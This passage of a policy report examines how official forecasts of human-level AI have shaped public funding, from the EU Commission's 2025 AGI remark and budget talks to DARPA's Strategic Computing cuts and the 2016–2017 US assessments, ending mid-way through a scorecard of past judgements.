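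The ICCL then found that at least one link in the reply came from ChatGPT and complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU bodies. A Commission spokesperson said that staff used AI in their daily work but "there is always human oversight", according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. The link does not show how von der Leyen's staff chose the date in May, but it raises the possibility that officials looked for some of the sources only after the ICCL asked for them.

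### The scientists' letter and the Commission's answer

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter to von der Leyen. It had 73 signatories from Europe and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and within a week more than 200 people had signed. They included psychologists, sociologists and ethicists as well as computer scientists.

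The signatories called her statement "unscientific and inaccurate". In the extract reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (peberanek, 2025), they wrote that she had relied on "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", and that repeating them damaged Europe's reputation as a source of scientific knowledge and helped to inflate a financial bubble. They also feared that the Commission's staff, who regulate AI companies and buy from them, would find it harder to question a supplier's claims once their president had endorsed those claims.

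Scientists asked von der Leyen to retract her comment about AI, examine other marketing claims about AI diligently and seek impartial scientific evidence. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. The spokesperson said that planning had to stay flexible and that responsible planning meant "preparing for different scenarios" rather than guessing the future, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*.

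The spokesperson fairly described what von der Leyen had concluded about the budget but described her remarks about AI poorly, since "We expect this to happen already next year" is a forecast with a date. The spokesperson also did not defend the sources, which were the signatories' main complaint.

In the passage about the Commission's sources, the signatories named Amodei, Huang and Altman but left out Bengio, a professor and the only person on the list who did not run an AI business. Including one professor doesn't prove that the date was sound, but a reader of that passage would think that the Commission had listened only to people with a commercial interest in AI.

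### Whether the forecast reached the money

If the critics are right that such forecasts misdirect public money, the Commission's budget should show signs of it. The Commission published its proposal for 2028 to 2034, worth nearly €2 trillion, on 16 July 2025, eight weeks after the speech. The main new source of money for AI would be a €410 billion European Competitiveness Fund, within a €589.6 billion part of the budget that also covers research and student exchanges, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes €410 billion Competitiveness Fund*.

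| | Speech, May 2025 | Budget proposal, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | The budget must be "less rigid" | Von der Leyen presents it as "more flexible" |
| AI | One of several strategic sectors in a new competitiveness fund | Part of the fund's "digital transition" area, one of four |
| Research | Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, remains separate | €175 billion for Horizon Europe |
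| Main reason given | Crises and rapid change, with AI as one example | Europe's competitiveness and independence |

The proposal clearly reflects the call for flexibility. The forecast was at most a small part of the reason, because von der Leyen attributed the design to her experience of one crisis after another, according to Euronews (2025). Most of her examples in May were such crises: the pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the loss of cheap energy, floods in Italy and an earthquake in Croatia. The Commission would have had much the same reasons to want more flexibility even if it had never considered human-level AI.

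There is no sign that the date determined any amount. The European Commission's summary, *Driving prosperity*, justifies the new fund by citing reports by two former Italian prime ministers, Enrico Letta on Europe's single market and Mario Draghi on its competitiveness. Both reports appeared in 2024, before the speech. AI shares its part of the fund with other digital technologies, so these totals don't show how much the Commission wanted to spend on AI.

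Rivalry is a better explanation of the Commission's enthusiasm for AI. On the day of her Paris speech, von der Leyen announced a plan to mobilise $206 billion of AI investment and said the AI race was "far from over", as AFP reported in Fortune's *EU to mobilize $206 billion in AI investment* (2025). In August 2026 she called AI "an economic and technological battle" and one of the most powerful ways to raise productivity, according to The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026). The productivity argument applies to AI that companies can already buy, and so does the Commission's strategy for getting more businesses to adopt AI, which starts from the fact that few small firms use it.

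The critics' best evidence comes from another document, the AI Continent plan, which the Commission launched in April 2025 to make Europe a leader in AI. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) quotes the plan, in which the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". This plan for public investment does include an expectation of AGI, though without a date. Kris Shrishak, a fellow at the ICCL, and Abeba Birhane, who studies AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin, signed up to the campaign against the speech.

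They are less convincing about the cost to taxpayers. They cite the Commission's generative AI tool, which should cost about €7 million over three years, and the nearly €200 million the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft for cloud computing between 2020 and 2024. But the tool is for work that staff do now, and most of the cloud spending came before the speech. They also object that the EU wants to triple its data centre capacity in five to seven years, when data centres already used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024. Electricity use is a serious objection to building data centres, but it would be just as serious if the EU wanted them for ordinary business software.

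### The negotiations in late 2026

The EU has not yet agreed on any of this money, which needs the consent of all 27 governments. On 21 November 2026 António Costa, president of the European Council, proposed a total of €1,780.9 billion, €204 billion (about 10 per cent) less than the Commission wanted. Libnanews' *EU budget* compares the figures for research at 2025 prices.

| Horizon Europe | € billion | Change from present budget |
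|---|---|---|
| Present budget, 2021–27 | 89.3 | – |
| Commission's proposal | 154.9 | +73 per cent |
| Costa's proposal | 140.0 | +57 per cent |

Costa therefore cut the Commission's figure for research by about the same proportion as the whole budget. He would raise competitiveness spending by 120 per cent and defence spending by 232 per cent over the present budget, according to The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms*.

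EU leaders met on 26 November to negotiate the seven-year budget and gave up after more than 12 hours. Spain and Italy wanted more for farming and poorer regions, while Germany and Sweden wanted a smaller budget with more emphasis on defence, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget*. The reported disputes were about who pays and who receives, rather than when AI will match people. The leaders will try again on 17 and 18 December. Costa wants a deal by the end of the year, and President Emmanuel Macron has said he cannot conclude one after that because of France's presidential election in April, according to AP's *A Ukraine loan is in limbo after EU budget talks stall*.

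### What a forecaster's interest proves

Amodei, Altman and Huang gain when governments expect rapid progress, as the critics say, but a financial interest doesn't make a forecast false. A drug company has an interest in the results of its own trials, and regulators respond by demanding the data rather than assuming that the drug doesn't work. The people who build the most advanced AI systems also know things about them that outsiders don't. And AI has advanced fast enough since the scientists wrote that the forecast now looks more plausible.

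Some simple arithmetic shows how much an interest should matter. Suppose that an official thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI will arrive within five years, and an executive then announces that it will. Suppose also that executives would say this 90 per cent of the time if it were true, and 60 per cent of the time if it were not, because the announcement attracts investors. The official's estimate should rise to

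(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 7.3 per cent

If a disinterested expert would make the same announcement only 10 per cent of the time when it was false, hearing it from the expert should raise the official's estimate to 32 per cent. In the earlier example, spending $20 billion to avoid losses of $200 billion was worthwhile if the probability was above 10 per cent. The expert's forecast would therefore justify the spending, while the executive's would not. The official should discount the executive's forecast without ignoring it, and she has good reason to pay for a second opinion.

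The same scrutiny should apply to "around 2050". Von der Leyen named no source for that date either, yet the signatories criticised only the newer one. A distant date is also a forecast, though it can seem cautious because it requires no action. A government that relies on it can waste money too, for instance by training people for work that machines will soon do.

A government that refuses to estimate the probability of human-level AI, and spends nothing on preparing for it, behaves the same way as one that has estimated the probability and found it too low to justify spending. This makes it hard to keep forecasts out of budgets entirely. Critics have a good case against trusting a particular company's predicted date, but a weaker case that officials can avoid making a forecast.

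### Independent assessment

The signatories proposed impartial evidence as the remedy, and the Commission already had ways to get it. In April 2024, a group of scientists nominated by Europe's academies had advised it to set up a European institute for AI in science, according to acatech's *We need A new European institute for AI in science* (2024). Von der Leyen had also called for an international panel on AI modelled on the one that assesses climate research, as VOV World's *EU chief wants global expert panel on AI* reports. She could have put the question about human reasoning to such advisers before giving a date.

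Public bodies are also more capable than the critics suggest. The Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. They can examine existing models to help check companies' claims about them. Forecasting is harder, because nobody can inspect a model that does not exist yet.

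An international panel of scientists led by Bengio publishes a yearly report on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. In the 2026 edition, the panel found that capabilities were still increasing and AI agents were becoming more autonomous, according to DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026). Unlike a speech, which has room for only one predicted date, a panel can set out its members' disagreements, as the Defense Science Board's task force did in 1984.

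But independence is hard to secure. In June 2026, Transparency International EU and three other groups asked the Commission to revoke the appointment of its new AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, because he chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which has large interests in AI (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov 2026, *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission*). A lack of commercial interest doesn't guarantee independence either, since Lighthill had no stake in AI and Flowers may still have steered him.

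### Milestones and steady research

Funders can also rely less on forecasts by paying in stages. In her May speech, von der Leyen said she wanted the EU to release each instalment of its funding only when the recipient had met agreed objectives. She was talking about the budget in general, but the method suits AI projects because a funder can respond to results without predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

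Suppose a ministry divides a €100 million project into four instalments of €25 million, with a test before each of the last three. If a hopeless project has a 40 per cent chance of passing each test by luck, the ministry will spend an average of about €41 million on it instead of €100 million. But if a good project has a 90 per cent chance of passing each test, it has only a 73 per cent chance of passing all three, so the ministry will stop more than a quarter of its good projects early. The tests also have to measure the right thing. DARPA and its speech researchers had numerical targets set in 1971, but still disagreed about whether the Harpy system had met them.

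Funding by milestones still requires forecasts, since somebody has to decide what a laboratory can achieve in two years. These forecasts are much easier to check than a predicted date for human-level AI, and if one is wrong, the funder loses one instalment. But milestones work badly for basic research, as McCarthy and his colleagues told DARPA in the 1970s.

The obvious alternative for that kind of work is a steady budget that isn't tied to a forecast date. The G6, a group of large European research organisations, has called for substantial investment in fundamental AI research, according to CNRS's *Artificial intelligence*. In 1966, ALPAC's members wanted similar support for computational linguistics. Stable funding would let laboratories keep their staff when fashions change and give applicants less reason to exaggerate.

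Protecting a budget from forecasts would not settle how large it should be, and a protected budget can keep a failing line of research alive for years. Protection also helps little with spending that has to come well before the need for it. According to the Council of the EU, Malta's government commented on a draft of the Competitiveness Fund that AI and the other technologies in the text use a great deal of energy, and asked the EU to invest in electricity supply and grids at the same time. Officials deciding how many power lines to build need some estimate of how much AI people will be using in ten years.

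## Why DARPA cut AI again in the late 1980s

In 1983 DARPA began Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme to fund AI by milestones. It set dates by which machines should drive themselves across country, advise fighter pilots and plan naval operations. Well before the ten years were up, DARPA had cut much of the AI research and put its hopes in faster computers.

The obvious explanation is that AI projects missed their milestones, as the broken-promises view predicts. DARPA might also have cut AI because someone judged that AI methods could not work, because new managers preferred other subjects, or because the whole agency was short of money. Roland and Shiman give enough figures and dates to test these explanations against one another.

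### The budget squeeze of 1986

Strategic Computing was short of money before anyone in charge of it turned against AI. DARPA had planned to spend $95 million on the programme in 1985 and $150 million in 1986. According to Roland and Shiman, the programme had $68.2 million in 1985, about $104 million in 1986 and $102.3 million in 1987.

Much of the 1985 shortfall came from moving research on gallium arsenide chips to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. In December 1985, the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act imposed automatic cuts across the federal budget to reduce the deficit. Reagan protected missile defence and military pay, so other defence programmes lost more. DARPA's leaders had some choice about where the cuts fell, and they took 62 per cent of them from the two offices that ran most of Strategic Computing.

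Within the programme, AI did better than research on new computer designs.

| $ million | January 1986 | After the 1986 cuts | 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 21.5 | 19.8 | 22.9 |
| New computer designs | Nearly 40 | Under 25 | 20.7 |

General budget pressure therefore explains why the programme shrank in 1986, but not why AI funding fell later. DARPA was cutting AI in 1988 even as the programme's budget rose to $132 million, its highest ever.

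The cuts also make the milestones harder to interpret, because where an application fell short, lack of money may have been a cause of the failure rather than a response to it. The teams working on the land vehicle and the naval systems did not get all the parallel computers they expected, and some insiders later blamed the cuts for the programme not achieving more.

### The land vehicle that passed its tests

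Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, built the eight-wheeled autonomous land vehicle and tested it near Denver. Its computers used camera images to detect the edges of the road, calculate the centre line and steer along it. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA official in charge, wanted an ambitious schedule. He asked computer vision researchers what they could achieve and then "sort of added twenty percent". They objected, and he settled for a goal between their estimate and his.

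| Date | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow a fairly straight road for 1 km, using vision at least 75 per cent of the way | Covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds (about 3.5 km/h), 86 per cent of it by vision |
| November 1985 | Drive at 10 km/h on a straight road, take a sharp bend at 3 km/h, turn round and return | Passed |
| Summer 1987 | Cross open country on a route the vehicle chose from a digital map | Drove around gullies, bushes and steep slopes, the first autonomous vehicle to do so |
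| November 1987 | Average 10 km/h on a road and reach 20 km/h | Averaged 14 km/h, reached 20 km/h, and avoided plastic bins at up to 8 km/h |

The vehicle was still far from the eventual goal of 60 km/h across country, but it had met the targets for these demonstrations. Missed milestones therefore do not explain why DARPA cancelled it five months after the last demonstration.

The way Martin Marietta met the targets better explains the cut. Shadows, low sun and dirt on the tarmac could all cause errors in the vision system, and the engineers needed different programs for different roads. One program assumed that the ground was flat, which made it fast but useless on hills. Because another demonstration was always a few months away, the company chose safe techniques that would work on the test track and had little time to try new research.

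The day after the November 1987 demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project. One of them, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University, praised the company's efforts but called the project "too much demo-driven". On the panel's advice, DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed for other laboratories, but few of them wanted it. Running it would have cost $3–4 million a year, and the Army, its intended user, had no requirement for robotic combat vehicles. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, a few days after Kelly left the agency.

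This sequence suggests that DARPA made the cuts because it had reached a new judgement about method, and that a change of managers made the decision easier. DARPA still supported work on self-driving vehicles and increased funding for NavLab, a converted van at Carnegie Mellon that at first drove at 10 centimetres a second so that researchers could try riskier ideas. A successor in the 1990s drove on highways at up to 62 miles an hour using neural networks, a method that Strategic Computing had largely ignored.

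### The pilot's associate and the Navy's planning systems

Two teams of contractors started building versions of the pilot's associate in 1986. In March 1988 Lockheed's version flew a mission in a simulated cockpit, where it dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot on evasive action. It needed 180 minutes to do the calculations for a 30-minute flight, according to the Good Science Project, but this did not put the project behind schedule because the planners were counting on faster computers by about 1990. The rival version from McDonnell Douglas did poorly.

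Soon afterwards DARPA told the Air Force to stop experimenting and produce something that could go into an existing aircraft. The agency was under pressure to show results, and a presidential commission had recommended in 1986 that it build more prototypes of usable equipment. Lockheed's engineers switched to a more conservative design. The final demonstration in June 1992 was officially an "unqualified success", but Carl Lizza, who managed much of the work for the Air Force, wrote that the cockpit displays were "anything but intelligent or intuitive". No such system was in operational use by the end of the decade.

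Roland and Shiman blame the change of orders. The Good Science Project puts more weight on the technology, which could not recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where the aircraft would be after them. Both may be right, since a team with more freedom to fail might have solved some of these problems. But DARPA changed the orders right after a successful test, which supports the view that the decision came from defence research policy rather than disappointment with AI.

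Naval battle management went much better. DARPA set up a test room at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor in 1986 and fed it the same data the commanders received. Officers used each version of the software and told the developers what to change. By 1987 an expert system that tracked which ships were ready for duty could do in 90 minutes what had taken the staff about 15 hours. A separate system on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* was too slow to keep up with events, but the Navy found it useful.

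DARPA had planned five expert systems for the headquarters, but only two were fully operational by the end of the 1980s. The Navy, which had helped fund the project from early on, still made them part of a larger command system. The work left DARPA's budget as the Navy took it over, so a fall in DARPA's spending on an application does not always mean the application had failed.

### Jacob Schwartz's case against AI

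Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in the autumn of 1987. He believed that AI was possible in principle but nowhere near ready for a crash programme. He compared such a programme to trying to row to the moon, which is impossible however many people row.

Schwartz gave his technical reasons in an article for a 1987 encyclopedia of AI. He argued that researchers had not found any "unifying principles of self organization", which would let a machine organise knowledge in many different fields. He thought expert systems worked because programmers had narrowed the problem and written clever code for it, and that the methods of the time broke down as problems grew larger. More money would therefore pay for more specialised programs without bringing researchers closer to a general one.

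If he was right, one of the programme's central projects was hopeless. DARPA was paying two companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build a general-purpose expert system "shell", which is the reasoning part of an expert system without the knowledge. A customer could add rules about ships, aircraft or any other subject. DARPA had originally wanted the shell to handle 30,000 rules and apply 12,000 a second. By 1987 Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the work at Teknowledge, described the goal as 10,000 rules or more.

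On his first trip to the west coast, Schwartz gave each contractor 15 minutes to justify its funding. He let the two companies' contracts continue but told them to expect no more money for the shells after 1990. Teknowledge's product arrived late and did less than the company had promised. In this case, the missed targets and the new judgement of feasibility were both reasons to cut funding.

| Work in Schwartz's office | What changed |
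|---|---|
| All AI and robotics | From $47 million in 1987 to under $31 million in 1989 |
| Expert systems | From $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990 |
| Autonomous land vehicle | Cancelled |
| Speech recognition and NavLab | Increased |
| Neural modelling, machine learning and computational logic | New programmes |
| Software for parallel computers | Money moved from AI and the applications |

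The pattern suggests Schwartz was acting on a technical judgement and not simply saving money. He spared speech research, where researchers were developing standard tests to measure progress, and cut expert systems, where he saw no route to a general method. But he had formed his opinion before he inspected the laboratories. After a half-hour briefing at Carnegie Mellon on three years of measured progress, he said he saw no improvement and no new ideas. He also had a research interest in parallel computers, the field he favoured.

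The episode somewhat resembles the Lighthill affair, though there is little evidence that DARPA picked Schwartz to give it the answer it wanted. One could suspect this because Craig Fields, the senior DARPA official who recruited Schwartz, supported the cuts and pressed him to go further. But Fields turned to Schwartz only after his first choice for the job had suddenly withdrawn.

Schwartz left in September 1989. His successor, Barry Boehm, a software specialist, had also been sceptical about AI, but Feigenbaum, McCarthy and other leading researchers visited and convinced him that their field depended on DARPA. Boehm restored the money that Schwartz had cut. Roland and Shiman describe no improvement in AI over those two years that would have justified the reversal on technical grounds, so it mattered who ran the office.

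Changes of manager only partly explain the changes in funding. Fields had pressed for the cuts, but he approved the restoration when he was DARPA's director. Boehm also chose more modest projects than those of 1983, such as software to help analysts examine images instead of replacing them. Although the amount of money changed with the manager, Schwartz's judgement that a general-purpose system was out of reach persisted after he left.

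### The neural network study

While Schwartz was cutting AI, another part of DARPA was considering a large investment in neural networks. Few researchers had worked on them since the perceptron fell out of favour, but a conference on them drew almost 2,000 people in the summer of 1987. Jasper Lupo of DARPA's Tactical Technology Office asked for position papers and received nearly 300. He then commissioned a national study, which ran from October 1987 to February 1988.

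MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) reports that the participants heard roughly 250 presentations. The physicist Richard Feynman, who spoke to them shortly before his death, asked what use neural networks were, how anyone knew, and how well other techniques did the same job. The study's director, Bernard Widrow of Stanford, warned that extravagant claims cast "a dark shadow" over the field, and that the field still had to prove it could solve important problems better than other methods. Lupo was more enthusiastic and expected neural networks to provide the next major advance in computing.

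The study recommended spending $400 million over eight years, according to Popular Science's *From the archives*. *Military Funding*, a web essay hosted by Swarthmore College, puts the figure at $390 million. In November 1988 the Pentagon announced $33 million over 17 months and said it would look at the results before deciding whether to spend more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* had described the expected programme as a "seed grant".

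DARPA committed about 8 per cent of the funding the study recommended, at a little under half the recommended yearly rate. This was a cautious response to a panel that included many neural network researchers, who had an obvious interest in the result. In 1983 DARPA had also taken advice from researchers who stood to benefit, but used it to draw up a ten-year plan.

The grant also makes it less certain that DARPA's support for AI fell. It was worth about $23 million a year, more than the $16 million that Schwartz's office cut from AI and robotics between 1987 and 1989. Lupo did not count neural networks as AI, and *Military Funding* quotes him as saying that "the future of machine intelligence is not AI". Most people today would count them. On that basis, DARPA's total spending on AI may not have fallen if the grant was additional to Schwartz's budget. Its support for expert systems and other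 programs built from explicit rules did fall, as one would expect if officials had lost faith in a method but not in the goal.

### The Lisp machine market and the end of the Fifth Generation

Companies that sold AI were in trouble by the time Schwartz arrived. Some made Lisp machines, computers designed to run AI programs written in Lisp. Their market collapsed when general-purpose workstations became powerful enough to do the same work. Start-ups that sold expert systems were also releasing products more slowly than their investors expected.

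DARPA had a stake in this market. It had bought Lisp machines for its researchers just as the field was turning to workstations, and in 1983 it had approved $6 million for Texas Instruments to develop a compact version, according to the Good Science Project. Teknowledge had written its shell in Lisp, but General Motors, one of its main corporate investors, wanted programs in C, a more widely used language. DARPA's second contract did not allow Teknowledge to spend the money on converting the shell to C.

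Roland and Shiman trace the new hostility to AI to these commercial failures, which probably made Schwartz's cuts easier to defend. But Schwartz's own argument was that AI lacked general principles, which would have applied equally if Lisp machines had sold well. The collapse was also weak evidence against AI, since customers were abandoning Lisp machines because ordinary computers could now run the same software.

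Japan's Fifth Generation project had even less to do with the cuts. It ended in the early 1990s, after Schwartz had left DARPA, without producing the conversational computers that Japan's industry ministry wanted. Roland and Shiman conclude that the project strengthened Japanese computing but did not put Japan ahead of the United States, whose lead in AI and software grew over the decade. Schwartz already thought in 1987 that hysteria about the project had helped persuade Congress to fund Strategic Computing.

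American officials still worried about Japan, but now about its chips and supercomputers. Shortly before Schwartz joined DARPA, a senior IBM official told him the company had to spend a billion dollars a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframes. Rivalry with Japan is therefore a poor explanation of why DARPA cut AI, but it helps explain what replaced AI.

### Supercomputers and the part Congress played

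Stephen Squires, who ran DARPA's research on new computer designs, had more results to show than the AI researchers. By 1988 the Connection Machine, one of the parallel computers he had supported, could sustain at least 2 billion arithmetic operations a second on large problems. Squires wanted to reach a trillion operations a second in the 1990s.

DARPA had paid for these computers so that machines could see and reason. But reasoning was hard to divide among many processors, as Kahn had warned in 1983, and the computers suited scientific problems such as weather forecasting better. Squires and his colleagues in other agencies therefore made "grand challenges" in science and engineering the new purpose of the research. Roland and Shiman think that speed had by then become an end in itself for Squires. The change is also consistent with a judgement of feasibility, since DARPA pursued the part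 of the programme that was working.

Congress made this easier by offering money for it. In August 1986, encouraged by Senator Al Gore, it asked the White House science office for a study of computer networks. The office widened the subject and in 1987 proposed a programme of supercomputing, software and networks costing an extra $1.74 billion over five years. The proposal warned that Japan and Europe threatened the American lead, and it left out AI. President George H. W. Bush's advisers resisted because they thought the government should not favour particular industries. Congress voted DARPA money for the programme in 1990 anyway, and Gore's High Performance Computing Act became law in December 1991.

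Congress did not order DARPA to cut AI. In 1985 a Senate committee tried to cut $42 million from the $142 million requested for Strategic Computing, but a group of senators had the money restored. Members of Congress later wanted to see products, and by the autumn of 1988 Fields was worried that the programme had no dramatic breakthrough to show them. DARPA published no annual report on the programme after 1988. In March 1990 Fields testified on the agency's budget without mentioning Strategic Computing by name.

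Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993, after spending just over $1 billion, and Congress never asked for an account of the results. If legislators had cut the programme for breaking its promises, they would presumably have asked which ones it had broken. DARPA's silence suggests that its leaders feared being asked, so broken promises probably influenced them even though Congress never punished the agency for any.

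### Whether Strategic Computing failed

Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme failed "for want of connection". The 1983 plan required better chips, computers, vision and expert systems, each ready when the others needed it. But DARPA started the applications at the same time as the research they depended on, so the people building them had to use whatever they could already buy. When the new components arrived, they often did not work together. Roland and Shiman doubt that any plan could have prevented this, because nobody can schedule inventions. They credit DARPA with important advances in components and think it probably spent the money at least as well as most government research programmes.

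Speech recognition is the best evidence for a more favourable verdict. By autumn 1989, a system called Sphinx could recognise a vocabulary of 1,000 words from any speaker with 94 per cent accuracy, almost as fast as they spoke. DARPA also gave contracts to Dragon Systems, a small company that in 1990 introduced a general dictation program for users who paused between words, and in 1997 introduced one for continuous speech. The National Research Council credits DARPA's yearly tests with spreading the best techniques quickly, but adds that they may have narrowed the range of methods researchers tried.

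Roland and Shiman say that speech research met or exceeded its 1983 goals, which seems generous. The plan called for one system that could understand 10,000 words in an office and another that could understand 500 in a noisy place such as a cockpit. In 1990 the researchers still could not handle noise or natural grammar, and their target for 1993 was 5,000 words in spontaneous speech.

DART was an expert system that helped the armed forces plan how to transport troops and equipment. In 1990 they used it to move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. The boldest claim made for Strategic Computing is that DART's contribution to the Gulf War alone justified everything DARPA spent on AI under the programme. Roland and Shiman repeat this claim but give no figures to support it. DART was certainly useful, but it was the kind of specialised program that Schwartz had said AI researchers could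 build. DARPA funded it under Boehm, after giving up on the general-purpose shell.

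## How accurate official judgements of AI have been

Jacob Schwartz cut DARPA's AI research because he judged that the methods of 1987 could not lead to a general-purpose machine. Whether funders should act on such judgements depends partly on how often officials and their advisers have been right about what AI can do and when.

Few officials said what would prove their judgements of AI wrong. A word like "remote" can fit almost any outcome if the reader chooses its meaning afterwards, so a fair score requires the same rule for every judgement. This report assesses each one by its original wording and date. Where an official gave no date, the test is what had happened ten years later. Two judgements, from 2016 and 2017, need a fuller account first because they dealt directly with human-level AI and gave detailed reasons.

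### The White House report of October 2016

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) in the last months of the Obama administration. The council defined "General AI" as a future system that behaves at least as intelligently as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". It reported, and agreed with, a consensus among private-sector experts that this "will not be achieved for at least decades". In the covering letter, the president's science adviser and chief technology officer wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match people's broad intelligence in the next 20 years (before October 2036).

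The council's main reason was that AI's successes did not seem to amount to anything general. Programs could play games, recognise images and translate, but each application seemed to need its own methods. Researchers had tried for decades to extend one method to everything and had made "little headway". The council also pointed to earlier mistakes, including Simon's forecast for chess and the early hopes for machine translation, which had become usable only in the previous few years. It thought it tempting but wrong to assume that a machine that had mastered one task would soon master the rest.

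Industry leaders were saying much the same. That December, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, said general AI was at least a couple of decades away, according to Android Authority's *DeepMind CEO* (2016).

The council's own evidence did not justify so much confidence. It cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. A 50 per cent chance spread evenly over the 24 years from 2016 implies a chance of about 42 per cent within 20 years, which is too high to call very unlikely. The council also cited a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin flip, and another which found that most predictions of general AI since 1950 had put it about 20 years away. The council used this record to warn against optimism, but it is equally a reason to doubt a pessimistic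 forecast for 2036.

The forecast had little effect on the council's recommendations. The council argued that worries about superintelligent machines should have "little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost the same things whether or not they were justified. Either way, the council said, the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and pay for research on longer-term capabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had long warned about such machines, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

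Although the council thought human-level AI was still far off, it wanted the government to steadily increase spending on AI research, especially basic research. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. Researchers had told the council that major advances in computer science took 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to mature use in industry. Companies would not fund enough basic research themselves, since they bear all of its cost while everyone shares the benefit.

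### What JASON told the Pentagon in January 2017

JASON is a group of scientists who advise the American government, mostly on defence. The Pentagon's research office thought it needed machines with general intelligence because existing robots coped badly outside the narrow settings they were built for. It asked JASON whether AI had made the breakthroughs needed to build such machines. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) answered, "Generally speaking, no."

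JASON called the success of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, a revolution. The basic ideas dated from the 1980s, but the networks needed fast graphics chips and large collections of labelled examples, which were both available only after about 2010. Deep networks now beat people at some kinds of image and speech recognition. But JASON wrote that "in the midst of an AI revolution", there were "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI".

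JASON argued that each advance stayed within its own field. A network trained on labelled photographs of animals could name animals and do nothing else. Winning at hard games proved little about general ability. In 1997 the New York Times suggested that a computer able to beat a human champion at the board game Go would be a sign that AI was becoming "as good as the real thing". DeepMind's AlphaGo did so in 2016 by combining neural networks with a very large search, but JASON saw no breakthrough in general thinking. The networks also made mistakes that no person would. Researchers added a faint pattern that looked like noise to a photograph of a panda, and a network then identified it as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

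JASON therefore advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI "modest" and to put significant money into AI that helps people do their jobs. It also recommended investing in the fastest-moving parts of AI, including deep learning.

One passage came close to predicting how AI would develop. JASON printed a street scene with an accordion player and asked whether another person in it would put money in the player's bag. No machine could discuss that question in 2017, but JASON thought it "by no means impossible" that deep learning could do so, given data on a wide enough range of human activities. Five months later, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. These models learned from vast amounts of text, most of it unlabelled, and later from images. JASON was right about the method and the need for broader data, but did not expect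 them to produce anything so general.

### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

The argument that every task needs its own method no longer holds, because a single model can now translate, write software and prove theorems. Researchers had given the council three examples of milestones that might show general AI was getting closer. AI has reached two of them: a method that covers applications which used to need several, and a system that applies what it learns from one task to very different ones, such as writing poetry in Russian after learning to translate English into Spanish. The third, a robot that does all routine housecleaning as well as a person, does not seem to exist yet.

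Mathematics has changed the most. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their subject. In December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026). These systems still fail often. In October OpenAI published solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given its model, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026).

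AI systems have progressed less evenly at AI research itself. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on a set of research tasks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one people had recently found. The better model achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain.

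People who follow this evidence closely still disagree about what comes next. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20 per cent chance that AI would improve itself rapidly and surpass every human expert before 2029.

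### The scores

| Judgement | Claim | Horizon | Test | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force study, cited in 1960 | Machines alone will do "much thinking or problem solving of military significance" by about 1980 | 1980 | Commanders rely on a machine's own plans or analyses | **Wrong.** In 1987 expert systems at Pearl Harbor still only assisted officers |
| ALPAC, 1966 | "No immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" | None given, so 1976 | Most readers can work from unedited translations | **Right**, though some scientists at Oak Ridge already did |
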